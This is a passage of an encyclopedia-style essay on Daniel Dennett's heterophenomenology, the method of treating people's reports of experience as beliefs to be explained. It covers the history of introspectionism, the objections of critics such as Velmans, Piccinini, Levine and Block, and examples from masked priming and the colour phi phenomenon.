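# Heterophenomenology: explaining reports of experience rather than the experiences themselves

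## The problem of studying experience through what people say

Heterophenomenology is a method for the scientific study of consciousness that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named and defended from 1982 onward. An investigator records what other people say about their experience, interprets their words as a set of beliefs, and then looks for the causes of those beliefs without assuming at the outset that they are true. "Phenomenology" here means a catalogue of the contents of conscious experience, and "hetero" comes from the Greek for "other". In *Who's on First?*, Dennett (2003) explains the term as the phenomenology of another person rather than oneself.

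A simple case shows why anyone would want such a method. A psychologist shows a woman two line drawings of solid objects and asks whether they show the same object from different angles. She presses the button for "same". When asked how she knew, she says she turned one shape in her mind until it matched the other. We can ask what her experience was like while she compared the drawings. We can also ask why she says, and evidently believes, that she was turning a shape.

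People easily confuse these two questions, because the most natural answer to the second is that she says it because it happened. But she might be loosely describing, in the only words she has, a process that involves no turning, and she would speak just as confidently. Dennett proposes working on the second question first, then seeing how much of the first remains.

### Experience from the inside and from the outside

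"Experience" in this literature covers whatever a person consciously undergoes, from seeing a tomato to having a toothache. Many philosophers hold that experiences have felt qualities, called qualia, such as the redness of seeing red. The psychologist Max Velmans pressed Dennett about them in an exchange of emails. *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* (Velmans 2001) gives as examples the bright appearance of the sun, the smell of new-mown grass and the sharp pain of a bee sting. Dennett replied that he had no qualms about any of these, but he objected to calling them qualia, because philosophers who do so go on to credit them with further properties that the smell of grass may well not have. Critics have often accused him of denying consciousness altogether, but he rejected the charge in those emails with some exasperation, since he doubted only the usual account of what experience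 is.

The woman with the drawings has a first-person point of view on what she did. She does not have to watch her own behaviour to find out that a shape seemed to her to be turning. Everyone else has only a third-person point of view. They can time her answers, scan her brain and write down her words. Sciences of meteors or magnets rely entirely on third-person observations. Dennett accepts that consciousness looks different, since everybody starts from something private, but he thinks ordinary scientific method can be extended to cover it, so psychology does not need a radical alternative. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*, holds that any solution has to explain how and why we feel. Much of the later argument is about whether an account of what people believe and say could do that.

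### Why psychologists gave up on introspection, and what came next

Experimental psychology began by trying to study experience directly. Wilhelm Wundt, who opened the discipline's first laboratory at Leipzig in 1879, identified the mind with consciousness. According to *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* (Velmans, 2007), he used controlled, measurable stimuli to produce particular conscious states, which he thought of as somewhat like chemical compounds. Trained subjects could break these states down into elements by introspecting, which meant attending closely to their experience and reporting it from moment to moment. Oswald Külpe in Germany and Edward Titchener at Cornell used this approach to compile long inventories of such elements.

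The laboratories' inventories of sensations did not agree. Velmans cites a count that the historian of psychology Edwin Boring published in 1942, which lists fewer than 12,000 distinct sensations from Külpe's laboratory in Germany and more than 44,435 from Titchener's at Cornell. Velmans attributes most of the gap to training, since the two laboratories had taught their subjects to attend to and describe experience in different ways. Chemists whose results differed that much could recheck their apparatus, but the psychologists had no equivalent check. If an observer at Cornell found an element that a German observer missed, he might have been more perceptive, or his training might have taught him to find it, and the reports were equally consistent with both explanations.

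The quarrel over "imageless thought" in the early 1900s was worse. Subjects in Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg described thoughts that came without any image or sensation. Titchener's subjects looked for such thoughts and found faint images or bodily sensations instead. The two sides even had trouble agreeing on who claimed what. *Imageless Thought*, a 1911 contribution to the dispute, quotes the British psychologist G. F. Stout, who held that grasping a meaning is a distinct mode of consciousness, not reducible to an image. Stout added that this was one constituent of a conscious state, which also contains some image or sensation. According to the article, advocates of imageless thought kept quoting him as if he had said something else. In response to the dispute, some German psychologists left the experimental study of thinking for the interpretive study of individual people, their motives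 and their values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*.

The reaction in America was more drastic. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, declared psychology a "purely objective experimental branch of natural science" whose goal was to predict and control behaviour in animals and humans. Introspection had no essential place in it. He complained, with some justice, that when an introspective finding could not be reproduced, its defenders blamed the observer's poor training and never the apparatus or the stimulus. Titchener (1914), in *On "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It"*, replied that all scientific methods ultimately rely on observation, which left room for introspection as a special kind of observation. He lost the argument, at least institutionally. According to Green (1997), in *Introduction to "Psychology as the Behaviorist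 Views it"*, behaviourism dominated much of North American psychology from 1920 to 1960.

Behaviourists gained data that two observers could agree on, but they also committed themselves to some odd theories. Watson took thinking to be nothing more than tiny movements of the vocal tract. In 1947 a researcher named Smith tested this idea by taking curare, a drug that paralysed his muscles, and said afterwards that he had been able to think and remember perfectly well. Velmans counts this as a refutation, and it is a good one, but it relies on Smith's report of what had gone on in his own mind, which is the kind of evidence Watson wanted psychologists to do without.

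A subtler behaviourism came from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who suggested in 1949 that mental states are dispositions to behave in certain ways. Ryle supervised Dennett's graduate work, and Velmans reads heterophenomenology as a descendant of this line of thought. That reading is partly right, but Dennett did not share the behaviourists' silence about experience. Newman, in *Dennett's Consciousness Explained*, points to the passage where Dennett rejects "feigning anesthesia", his phrase for pretending that conscious states do not exist. Dennett wrote there that if he wanted to deny some apparent feature of consciousness, he had to show that it was an illusion.

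Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical tradition called Phenomenology (with a capital P), proposed a different first-person method. He asked philosophers to "bracket" the outside world by suspending every assumption about what really exists and describing only how things present themselves in consciousness. Dennett grouped Husserl with Wundt and Titchener as people who never found a method everyone could accept, yet he also called his own practice of withholding judgment on whether other people's beliefs are true the third-person parallel to Husserl's bracketing. Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, objects that Husserl was not introspecting at all.

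In an email debate with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Dennett (2001) said that the introspectionism of the early laboratories failed because it gave subjects "more authority than they can handle". Watson's remedy had been to stop treating subjects as witnesses to their own minds. Dennett wanted investigators to keep listening to them without granting them that authority.

### The texts

Dennett developed this method over twenty-five years, mostly in reply to critics. He set it out in *How to Study Consciousness Empirically* (1982). The investigator compiles what the subject wants to say about her experience, and stays neutral even on whether she is a "zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. In Chapter 4 of *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett added a comparison with fiction. The investigator treats the subject's account as a text that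 defines a world, much as Conan Doyle's stories define the world of Sherlock Holmes.

*The Fantasy of First-Person Science* (2001) grew out of Dennett's debate with the philosopher David Chalmers at Northwestern University. Its contribution was a challenge to name one reputable experiment that violates the method or goes beyond it. *Who's on First?* (2003) was partly an attempt to clear up confusion, some of which Dennett blamed on his own earlier presentation, and it defined the method's boundaries more sharply.

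Dennett's book *Sweet Dreams* (2005) collected several of these arguments and used them against the intuition that zombies are possible. Anthony Freeman reviewed it for Times Higher Education in *An exercise in exorcism* (2006) and called it "something of a ragbag". By his account, its central claim is that a science of consciousness should explain people's beliefs about their experiences, because the experiences that critics want explained directly are out of reach in theory and in practice. *Heterophenomenology Reconsidered* (2007) answered a set of papers in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, several of them by defenders of Husserl. In it, Dennett argued that critics kept reinventing his method while trying to replace it.

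### Four kinds of experiment

To show where the method sits, Dennett arranges experiments on an ascending scale:

1. experiments on anaesthetised animals;
2. experiments on awake animals;
3. experiments on human subjects in what he calls "behaviorese", where the experimenter treats people as much like laboratory rats as possible, trains them with small rewards, and tells them and asks them very little;
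4. experiments in which human subjects collaborate, make suggestions, talk with the experimenter and say what it is like.

With the two drawings, a physiologist could find out which brain cells in an anaesthetised animal respond to the edges of a shape. An awake animal could learn to choose between matching and mismatching pairs, and a person trained in behaviorese could do the same faster by pressing a button. The idea of turning a shape comes up only at the fourth step, when someone asks the woman how she did it, so Dennett thinks only this step offers much hope of taking subjectivity seriously.

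The fourth step looks like first-person science, or perhaps second-person, since two people are talking to each other. Dennett insists that it remains third-person science if the experimenter runs it properly. The woman's remark is an event in the laboratory that anyone present can observe and record. So is her button press, if its meaning was agreed beforehand. In this literature, "report" covers both. The investigator is not entitled to infer "she turned the shape" from "she says that she turned the shape" without further evidence.

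### Does the method exclude anything?

Dennett writes that "Heterophenomenology is nothing new", since psychophysicists, cognitive psychologists and clinical neuropsychologists have used it all along. He describes his own contribution as a rationale and a clumsy name. In an essay for a special issue of the journal *Cognition* on the neuroscience of consciousness, he pointed out that the hundreds of experiments discussed there all conformed to the method, and he told Goldman that the editors and referees agreed. In the 2001 emails, Velmans granted that the method describes the practice of cognitive science "pretty well", but added that Dennett's real aim was to make that practice fit his philosophy of consciousness.

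Fitting standard practice does little to support heterophenomenology, though. Velmans prefers a policy he calls critical phenomenology, in which the investigator accepts that the subject's experiences are real but interprets her reports with caution. He turned Dennett's challenge around by asking for one experiment that critical phenomenology could not accommodate, and was confident that Dennett would find none. If every experiment fits both policies, the fit is no reason to prefer either. *A philosophical critique of heterophenomenology* goes further and rejects the appeal to standard practice, arguing that it equivocates between two meanings of "heterophenomenology".

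Anthony Jack, a consciousness researcher who co-edited the collection in which *Who's on First?* appeared, raised a related worry in private correspondence with Dennett. He thought heterophenomenology was a method only in the sense that empiricism is one. In his view, Dennett had made the goalposts so wide that everything went in, and he asked what Dennett was objecting to: "So what exactly is a foul?"

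Dennett answers that "lone-wolf autophenomenology", in which an investigator describes her own experience, with herself as the only subject, and offers the description as a scientific result, is a foul. He does not object to investigators studying themselves. Scientists have always tried their own experiments, to check a hunch about how the experience feels or to catch some feature of the set-up that might spoil the results. But he counts these trials as pilot studies, which become science when the investigator runs a controlled experiment on other people who do not know what she expects. If she becomes convinced of some feature of consciousness that she cannot confirm in this way, her conviction can inspire a theory. Other researchers can also treat the fact that she holds it as a datum and try to explain it, but they cannot assume that it is true.

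Heterophenomenology permits Smith's curare experiment. Smith was both an author of the study and its subject, but his colleagues monitored him and recorded what he told them, so his testimony was data in an investigation that did not depend on him alone.

This is a rather thin reply to Jack. Dennett himself doubts that anybody working on consciousness disagrees with the ban, so the one practice he rules out is one he thinks nobody wants to adopt. His idea of third-person science looked no narrower in 2007. He then counted several studies as third-person, although the researchers had called them first-person, on the grounds that the subjects were people other than the investigators.

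The ban would not even have stopped the introspectionists. Wundt's laboratory normally had one person present the stimulus and another observe and report, and students often swapped roles. The introspectionists differed from Dennett in the status they gave the report. When a trained observer at Cornell reported a new element of sensation, Titchener could add it to the inventory of elements, whereas Dennett would record only that the observer believed there was one, and would then ask whether the observer's training or something else had led to that belief.

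## From speech to a catalogue of beliefs

To record only that an observer believes something, an investigator has to infer her beliefs from the sounds she makes. This takes several steps, each of which requires an assumption.

Suppose the woman with the two drawings takes part in a recorded session. She presses the left-hand button 2.4 seconds after the drawings appear. The investigator asks how she knew, and she says, "I turned the right one round in my head till it clicked." He asks what the turning was like. She says that it was smooth, that the shape was greyish, and that there was something else about it that she can't put into words. He asks whether it was hard work. She says, "Oh, exhausting," and laughs.

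### Sounds into words

The investigator starts with recordings of the subject's voice, her movements, the electrical activity of her brain and the moment she pressed the button. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett counts only these recordings as data. So far her answer is just a noise, which a physicist could in principle explain as he would explain the noise of a car engine. The investigator needs to trust only his equipment, but he can still lose information. If he keeps the sound and throws away the video, he will never know that she twisted her hand in the air as she said "turned".

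Dennett would then give the tape to three trained stenographers working separately, because an experimenter who typed it himself might hear what he hoped to hear. If two stenographers write "till it clicked" and the third writes "till it flicked", the investigator can follow the majority or throw the word out. Dennett expects them to disagree on far less than one per cent of the words on a good tape.

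Stenographers interpret more than they notice. If a subject says that a spot moved "from reft to light", they will write "from left to right", because nobody would want to say the other thing. They assume that she speaks English and is trying to say something. A typist could not correct a tape of pig grunts this way, since nobody knows which grunts would be slips.

This sort of tidying can destroy evidence. In the study *Intrusions of a drowsy mind*, a participant named Massey closed his eyes and observed his stream of consciousness. Whenever it took an unpredictable turn, he pressed a button and described what had happened into a dictation machine. In one of his 191 reports, the nonsense word "Leeshoe" came to him while he was imagining some sort of overhanging canopy. A typist who changed "Leeshoe" to the nearest English word would have removed what the researchers were looking for. Massey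 also rated how incongruous each report was, from 0 to 5, so he was interpreting his own words, which heterophenomenologists normally have someone else do.

### Words into speech acts

A transcript records the woman's words but not whether she was asserting something, correcting herself or making a joke. To find out, the investigator adopts what Dennett calls the intentional stance. He treats the source of the noises as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and explains what she says by what she believes and wants. "Rational" here means only, roughly, that she has reasons for saying things and will not usually say what she thinks is false unless she gains something by it.

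Without this stance he would have to record "exhausting" as a complaint of fatigue. But she laughed, the task took her 2.4 seconds, and people do joke about small efforts, so he reads it as irony. "The right one" could mean the drawing on the right or the correct drawing. "Clicked" could mean that she imagined a clicking sound, or only that the match suddenly became obvious. He can ask her about both. Dennett wants the investigator to keep clearing up such doubts until only one interpretation is plausible.

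The wording of the experimenter's questions matters. "Did you hear the click?" suggests an answer more strongly than "What do you mean by 'clicked'?" does. Some subjects also say what they think the experimenter would like to hear. If a subject notices that he perks up at the word "turned", she may report more turning. Dennett relies on ordinary laboratory precautions against this. Experimenters tell subjects that they want to hear whatever the subjects believe, and they hide which beliefs they are hoping for. A subject who wants to cooperate and earn her fee then has no better option than to say what she thinks.

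Some researchers would prefer the experimenter and subject to build up deep trust. Dennett distrusts this approach and cites Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his questioners. An experimenter and a subject can unwittingly talk each other into a belief that would fail a proper test.

An honest subject who has no wish to please can still mislead. Dennett's earlier paper *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* sketches how a person might produce a report, though he called the sketch amateur and oversimplified. A control unit puts a question to a short-term memory store. When an answer comes back, the unit may censor it, interpret it using other information, draw an inference from it or pass it on unchanged. It then sends an order to a speech unit, which Dennett compared to a White House press secretary. Suppose the woman's memory yields only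 that the shapes matched, and she infers that she must have turned one of them. She would say the same sentence as someone who remembered turning it, and just as sincerely. The stenographers would type identical transcripts, and at this stage the investigator does not try to tell the two cases apart.

### What a button press means

Before the trial the investigator told the woman that the left button meant "same object", and she understood and agreed. Dennett calls her button press a conventionally fixed speech act. Its meaning depends on the exact instructions. If the investigator told her to hurry, the press means something like "my snap judgement is that they match". If he told her to take her time, it means that she is fairly sure they match. In another experiment the same movement might fire an imaginary gun, and then she would not be reporting anything. So the investigator has to record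 the instructions along with the presses.

She might also forget halfway through which button is which, and the investigator can catch that by including some trials that are too easy to get wrong. A button press happens at a definite moment, while a spoken sentence takes seconds. But the subject can report only what the investigator thought of beforehand. If the woman decided that the drawings were mirror images, she would have no button for that.

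Her words and presses are part of what Dennett calls the total data set, which also includes whatever researchers can find out about events in her brain and surroundings at the time. The investigator needs this other evidence to explain why she believes what she does, because she cannot identify most of the causes herself. If she reports that the shape jerked halfway round, and the monitor's log shows a flicker at that moment, the flicker probably explains why she reported a jerk, but it would not appear in the transcript. Brain recordings could also help by showing whether anything that happened in those 2.4 seconds resembled what she described.

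### What kind of thing a belief is

The investigator can now write some entries. The woman believes that she turned the right-hand drawing, that it moved smoothly, that it looked greyish, and that the match became obvious all at once. He does not write that she found the task exhausting. Dennett separates four levels that people tend to run together:

- (a) conscious experiences themselves: the turning, if there was any
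- (b) beliefs about these experiences: her belief that she turned the drawing
- (c) verbal judgements that express those beliefs: her assertion that she turned it
- (d) utterances: the noises on the tape

The investigator starts with the subject's utterances and infers her beliefs from them. He stops there because, Dennett argues, any experiences she does not believe she has are as inaccessible to her as they are to him.

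Dennett wants to commit himself to as little as possible about what beliefs are, so he leaves open whether they are sentences written in the brain, arrangements of neurons or states of a non-physical soul. He recommends treating them as theorists' abstractions, like the Equator or a centre of mass. A hoop's centre of mass lies in the empty space in the middle, but predicting how the hoop will tip requires knowing where it is. Another of his comparisons is horsepower, which accurately measures the power of engines that contain no horses. He also borrows a point from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Physicists describe an object's state by relating it to a number, such as its weight in grams. Similarly, an investigator who says the woman believes she turned the drawing is relating her state to the proposition that she turned it.

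Dennett did not think this made beliefs arbitrary. *Contextual emergence of intentionality (2014)* quotes his thought experiment about Martians who are superb physicists. By tracking particles, they can predict days ahead what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, without ever noticing brokers or bids. Dennett held that they would still miss perfectly objective patterns in human behaviour, which an observer can describe only by attributing beliefs and desires. The woman's belief is part of such a pattern. Somebody who knows she holds it can predict that she will expect a bigger turn to take longer, and that she will be puzzled if told she solved the problem by counting corners.

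Beliefs are a little harder to measure than the comparison with horsepower suggests. Two engineers who test the same engine will get almost the same figure, but two people interpreting "it clicked" may disagree about what it means, with no instrument to settle the question. Dennett asks for three stenographers to check the words but no similar panel to check the meanings, though an investigator could easily add one.

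### The world according to the subject

Together, the woman's beliefs describe her heterophenomenological world, which contains the laboratory, the drawings on the screen, and a greyish shape that turns smoothly until it matches. Only part of this world is "inner". The 2024 article *What is it like to be a bot?* argues that in practice heterophenomenologists aim to describe the external environment as the subject perceives it.

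Dennett uses the Sherlock Holmes stories to explain which questions the investigator asks about this world. Readers of Conan Doyle agree that Holmes was cleverer than Watson without supposing that either man existed. They also know things Doyle never wrote, such as that Holmes's London had no jet planes. Some questions have no answer. Holmes and Watson took the 11:10 from Waterloo one summer's day, but it is neither true nor false that the day was a Wednesday. Nobody asks how Doyle found out the colour of Holmes's easy chair, and the investigator likewise accepts that the shape in the woman's world was greyish without asking how she knows. The comparison holds even if she did not intend to write fiction, because we can also discuss a biographer's Queen Victoria without deciding whether the real queen was like that.

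The word "fiction" can mislead here because it covers both the woman's belief and the shape she believes in. Her belief is an abstraction that describes a real person, as horsepower describes a real engine. The turning shape is, at first, more like a fictional character such as Mr Pickwick. If the investigator later finds a process in her brain that is enough like a turning shape, Dennett would let him say that she had been talking about that process all along. *A narrative method for consciousness research* proposes treating verbal reports as possibly genuine accounts and not merely as fictions of a sort, but Dennett had already allowed that the fiction might turn out to be true.

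Unlike a finished novel, a subject can also fill gaps in her account. The woman never said which way the shape turned, so the investigator can ask. She may remember, or she may say "clockwise" because she feels she should answer. Either way, the investigator adds "clockwise" to her world and, if he is careful, writes down the question next to it. If she later decides that the shape was not grey, he changes the entry. Dennett gives subjects "total, dictatorial authority" over how things seem to them but no special authority over the causes. If she says that her visual cortex turned the shape, the investigator records this as her belief about her brain, but he has no particular reason to think she would know. The comparison with novelists is limited because novelists cannot be wrong about their own characters, while Dennett thinks that people often misdescribe their own experience.

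### Feenoman and the fire

Unlike novelists, laboratory subjects do not think they are making things up, so Dennett invented an example with sincere believers, a tribe that worships a forest god called Feenoman. Visiting anthropologists could convert, or they could stay agnostic and write down what the believers tell them. Some say that Feenoman has blue eyes and others say brown, so the anthropologists ask more questions, ignore the jokers and gradually build up a full description of the god, including his habits and life story. They can leave contradictions in it if the devout really do disagree.

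The believers are the authorities on this description, but they may find it unnerving that the anthropologists are so polite and never challenge anything. A believer who adopted this attitude would no longer be truly devout.

The anthropologists might later discover a real blue-eyed man who heals the sick, swings through the trees, and caused most of the sightings. Some believers would revise their beliefs, and others would insist that the god existed as well as the man. Dennett adds that the man would have to be a good deal like the god to count as him, since finding a thin violinist in Miami who hates children and never buys gifts would not show that Santa Claus is real.

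The anthropologists can compare many people's accounts of the same god, but the psychologist can't do this for the woman's grey shape, because only she can describe it. If another subject says that his shape had no colour, the psychologist has learned about his world and has no reason to correct the description of the woman's.

The same attitude looks much odder when the subject is talking about something that matters to her. Dennett imagines somebody bursting into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire. He stays in his chair and writes down that subject S believes the building is on fire. When she insists, he asks what it is like for her to think so. He takes her seriously as a source on what she believes, but ignores her warning. Dennett rightly calls this reserve "somewhat creepy". We ordinarily treat what people tell us as a reason to believe it, and the heterophenomenologist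 suspends this habit, though he does not conclude that there is no fire. In practice, any sane investigator would run. He could also check for a fire by looking into the corridor, but he cannot check for the grey shape that way.

Dennett advises investigators not to draw attention to their neutrality, since people like to be believed. The method therefore involves a little tact, or concealment.

### What she could not put into words

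The woman also said that she could not describe something about the turning. Dennett tells the investigator to record even this as a belief, namely that the turning had a feature she cannot describe. A theorist will then have to explain what the feature is and why she has no words for it or, if she is wrong, why she believes in it. Dennett thinks the best possible evidence that she cannot describe something is that she fails to describe it and admits that she can't. If she insists that the feature is indescribable in itself, the investigator notes that at least she cannot describe it now.

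When a subject says an experience has features she can't describe, the investigator can accurately record that she believes this, but the record is rather uninformative. Two subjects might have in mind indescribable features with nothing in common, and the investigator would write the same entry for both. Their response times or brain recordings might still differ, but he could not tell the two cases apart from their words.

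### Whether interpretation is already theory

Dennett calls the beliefs "pretheoretical data", meaning that investigators collect them before anyone builds a theory to explain them. But the investigator has already assumed a shared language, a sincere speaker and a rational agent who sometimes jokes. Dennett replies in a footnote that this is theory only in a minimal sense, because the investigator presupposes only that the subject can communicate meaningfully. A zombie would meet that condition too, and the investigator would arrive at the same world for it as for a conscious person. But investigators cannot find a coherent interpretation of just anything. Dennett says that if somebody discovered a consistent way to read the waving of a tree's branches as commentary on politics, that would be a wonder in need of explanation, even if some prankish engineer turned out to be behind it.

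The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini refereed the 2003 paper, and says that this footnote was Dennett's only change in response to his report, which did not satisfy him. In *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, Piccinini argues that "belief" is a theoretical term in a science of mind, and that it has a thin sense and a thick one. In the thin sense, you believe whatever you sincerely say you believe, because sincerely saying it is part of believing it. In the thick sense, a belief is a state that actually occurs in your head, so you might sincerely assert something without being in that state, perhaps because you are deceiving yourself. Piccinini thinks that scientists are looking for thick beliefs, and that they cannot always reliably infer these from what people say.

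Piccinini's example is his daughter telling him that she isn't hungry. He rarely concludes that she believes this. Depending on what else he knows, he may conclude that she isn't hungry or that she doesn't like the food. The example is a weak objection to Dennett, since anyone who took the intentional stance would reason in much the same way. A girl who wants to avoid her dinner has a reason to say she isn't hungry whatever she believes. Piccinini also asks where Dennett explains how to tell sincere reports from misleading ones. Dennett's 1991 precautions against subjects who want to please answer at least part of this question.

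The difference between thin and thick beliefs causes more trouble. Marcin Miłkowski, who translated *Sweet Dreams* into Polish, replied to Piccinini that Dennett means thin beliefs, and that verbal reports will never settle which representations are in the brain. This reading protects Dennett's neutrality, but it means that the entries add little to the reports. If an investigator writes that the woman believes she turned the drawing, he goes only slightly beyond the fact that she sincerely said so. He can now predict what she will say tomorrow and what will surprise her, and he will have to change the entry if he is wrong.

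But then Dennett is relying on a theory, the everyday one we all use to make sense of each other. "Pretheoretical" is too strong, unless it means prior to any theory of consciousness. In that narrower sense his claim holds up fairly well, because two theorists can agree on every entry in the woman's catalogue while disagreeing about whether there really was a grey shape in her mind. Piccinini would rather do without the catalogue. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* proposes that investigators interpret reports directly in terms of the mental states people are talking about, rather than their beliefs about those states.

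## Why beliefs about experience are the primary data

Before Piccinini, the philosopher Joseph Levine, a defender of qualia, also wanted data more basic than beliefs about experience. In 1994 he objected that our judgements about our experiences are not enough, because the experiences themselves are "the primary data to which a theory must answer". In *Get Real*, a long reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) credited Levine with seeing that a believer in qualia must either say this or accept heterophenomenology.

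Levine's view is easy to sympathise with. If the woman with the two drawings gets a toothache during the session, she wants the ache explained, and learning why she believes she has one won't satisfy her.

Dennett answers that nobody could list her experiences before having a theory. The investigator has worked back from the noises on the tape to her beliefs, and Levine wants him to go one step further. Dennett thinks he would gain nothing by it:

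1. A list of her experiences and a list of her beliefs about them can fail to match in two ways. She may have an experience that she does not believe she has, or she may believe in an experience that she does not have.
2. Suppose she has an experience that she does not believe she has. Perhaps the grey shape looked blue for an instant and she has no inkling of it. Then the blue is as inaccessible to her as it is to the investigator, and neither of them could have listed it.
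3. Suppose she believes in an experience that she does not have. Perhaps she never had an experience of smooth turning and only thinks she did. Then there is no such experience to explain, and the investigator has to explain why she believes in it.
4. So if he starts from her beliefs, he leaves out nothing that she could have told him and includes nothing spurious.

### Which steps the critics reject

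Some philosophers think nobody could have an experience like the unsuspected blue in step 2. Shabasson (2024) quotes two of them in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*. Philip Goff holds that when you feel a pain, you know how it feels. Chalmers holds that having a red experience puts you in some kind of epistemic contact with it, and that a red experience without such contact is conceptually impossible.

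Dennett can accept Goff's remark that whoever feels a pain knows it. If people know about all their experiences, their beliefs already cover all of them. Chalmers might say that the woman is in contact with the blue without having formed a belief about it, but until she forms one she has nothing to tell the investigator. Goff's remark is also compatible with step 3, because someone could still wrongly believe that she feels a pain. Dennett points out that to avoid step 3 you would have to claim to be infallible about your own experience, which few people want to do.

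The philosopher Robert Van Gulick accepts that some experiences are too brief to produce a belief or a report, and that nobody could detect them. He thinks there would still be a fact about what they were like. The philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme also accept unreportable experiences, but they reject the claim in step 2 that the investigator is no better placed than the subject. They think the investigator can find evidence of such experiences in the subject's behaviour and brain. This is a much more serious challenge, because the investigator could then add entries to the subject's list that she could not add herself.

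Levine's complaint does not seem to depend on hidden experiences. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) quotes a reply to Block in which Levine wrote that subjectivity "involves access essentially". His complaint applies to the ordinary case that steps 2 and 3 leave out, where the woman sees grey and believes that she sees grey. An investigator might trace her belief from the screen through her eyes and visual cortex to her speech without explaining why seeing grey feels like anything.

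Dennett answers this with a separate claim, that there is no difference between something really seeming pink to you and your sincerely believing that it seems pink to you. Levine agrees that if this is right, they have nothing left to argue about. Dennett admits that he simply asserted the claim at that point in *Consciousness Explained*, and says his grounds for it are in his argument against the "Cartesian Theater", an imagined place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer.

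I think the two sides also use "data" differently, since it can mean either the evidence an investigator starts with or whatever a theory has to explain.

Dennett argues convincingly that, before anyone has a theory, the woman's beliefs are the best available list of the data. His argument does much less to show that a theory explaining all her beliefs would explain everything.

Unnoticed experiences could still exist, just as Neptune existed in 1800, before any astronomer knew it was a planet. Steps 1 to 4 show only that an investigator cannot start from experiences that nobody suspects. A theory might still lead the investigator to them, though Dennett's favourite laboratory example shows how hard that would be.

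### A word that nobody remembers seeing

In a masked priming experiment, the experimenter flashes a word, called the prime, on a screen very briefly, then immediately shows a mask, which is a blank or randomly patterned rectangle. Next he shows the first letters of a word, say "fri", and asks the subject to complete it. Subjects primed with "cold" are more likely to answer "frigid", and those primed with "scared" are more likely to answer "fright" or "frightened". Both groups sincerely say that they saw only a blank rectangle and then the letters.

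Dennett offers two hypotheses:

- **Seen and forgotten.** The subjects were conscious of the prime, but the mask made them forget it at once. It still influenced their answers.
- **Never consciously seen.** The subjects extracted information from the prime unconsciously, and the mask stopped it from reaching consciousness.

However carefully she attends, a subject cannot tell whether she saw "cold" and instantly forgot it or never saw it, because either way she has the same memories and will say the same thing just as confidently. Dennett tells her to report any glimmer of a word, since the experimenter may have set the timing wrong for her. If she reports none, the investigator leaves the prime out of her heterophenomenological world and postpones the question of why it is missing.

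A cleverer task does not help much. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, describes an experiment by Debner and Jacoby, who told subjects to complete the letters with any word except the prime. Subjects who were aware of the prime could avoid it, but when it appeared too briefly for them to be aware of it, they favoured it. Subjects who had experienced the word and forgotten it could not avoid it either, so the result fits both the hypothesis that they never experienced it and the hypothesis that they forgot it. Block counts experiments of this kind as evidence for experience without access, as the philosopher Ian Phillips notes in *In defense of a distinction*.

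Dennett thinks a theory could settle whether subjects were conscious of the masked prime if researchers had already confirmed it in other settings, and if it separated the discriminations people can make unconsciously from those that require consciousness. Suppose the prime had a feature that, in every other setting, people could pick out only when they were conscious of it. That would be a "(fairly) good reason" to think the subjects saw the prime and forgot it. They would first learn from the theory that they had been conscious of it. The theory would also have to count as conscious most of what we ordinarily call conscious. Dennett would dismiss a theory on which nobody is ever conscious of sounds.

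The qualifier "(fairly)" is warranted, because a sceptic could reply that the masked prime is the first known case of people picking out that feature unconsciously. To answer this, the theorist would have to explain why the feature requires consciousness and derive a new prediction from that explanation.

Brain recordings alone have the same weakness. Logothetis and Schall trained macaques to respond to a shift in what they saw, and found that activity in a region of the cortex accompanied the shift. Dennett asks what we should say if the same activity turned up in people who denied noticing the shift, although their eyes moved as if they had detected it. We could conclude that the activity has nothing special to do with consciousness, or that these people were conscious of the shift without knowing it.

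### A spot that changes colour too early

The psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published a stranger example in 1976. They flashed a coloured spot for 150 milliseconds, waited 50 milliseconds, and flashed a spot of a different colour a short distance away. Two flashes like these normally look like one moving spot. Their subjects said the spot changed colour abruptly about halfway across. If the first spot was red and the second green, the subjects seem to have seen green before the green light came on.

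Since nobody can see the future, the brain must have supplied the middle of the journey after the second flash. Dennett describes two ways this might happen. In the Stalinesque version, the brain waits for the green spot, adds the missing motion, and only then presents the result to consciousness, as Stalin's officials scripted show trials in advance. In the Orwellian version, the subject is first conscious of a stationary red spot and then of a stationary green one, and the brain immediately rewrites her memory, as the Ministry of Truth rewrites old newspapers in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

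If the Orwellian version is right, she never had the experience of motion that she believes she had, as in step 3. She cannot tell which version is right, and in either case the investigator records that she believes she saw a moving spot change colour halfway.

Dennett stops being neutral at this point. In 1994 he wrote that nobody can distinguish the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of metacontrast, a form of masking in which one shape hides another shown just before it, and that the two accounts are therefore equivalent. Yet in 2003 he complained that Chalmers had misread him as seeing no reason to prefer any of the hypotheses about masked priming. Scientists might find a reason to prefer one, he said, or good reasons to call the question ill-posed. The two statements are compatible if heterophenomenology leaves the question open and the claim of equivalence comes from Dennett's own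 theory of consciousness, but Chalmers had some excuse for the misreading.

Dennett supports the theory partly by comparing consciousness with fame. He imagines Jim, who has written a remarkable first novel. *Time* has prepared a cover story and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show, but then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody pays attention to anything else for a month. Jim was about to be famous but never was, even for a moment, because being famous just is having the usual effects on people. Similarly, Dennett says, information in the brain that never influences memory, speech and decisions in the usual ways was only potentially conscious.

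This would rule out the seen-and-forgotten hypothesis if we accepted it, but it is not an independent argument against unnoticed experiences, because Block agrees that fame consists of its effects but denies that experience does.

### Seeing more letters than one can name

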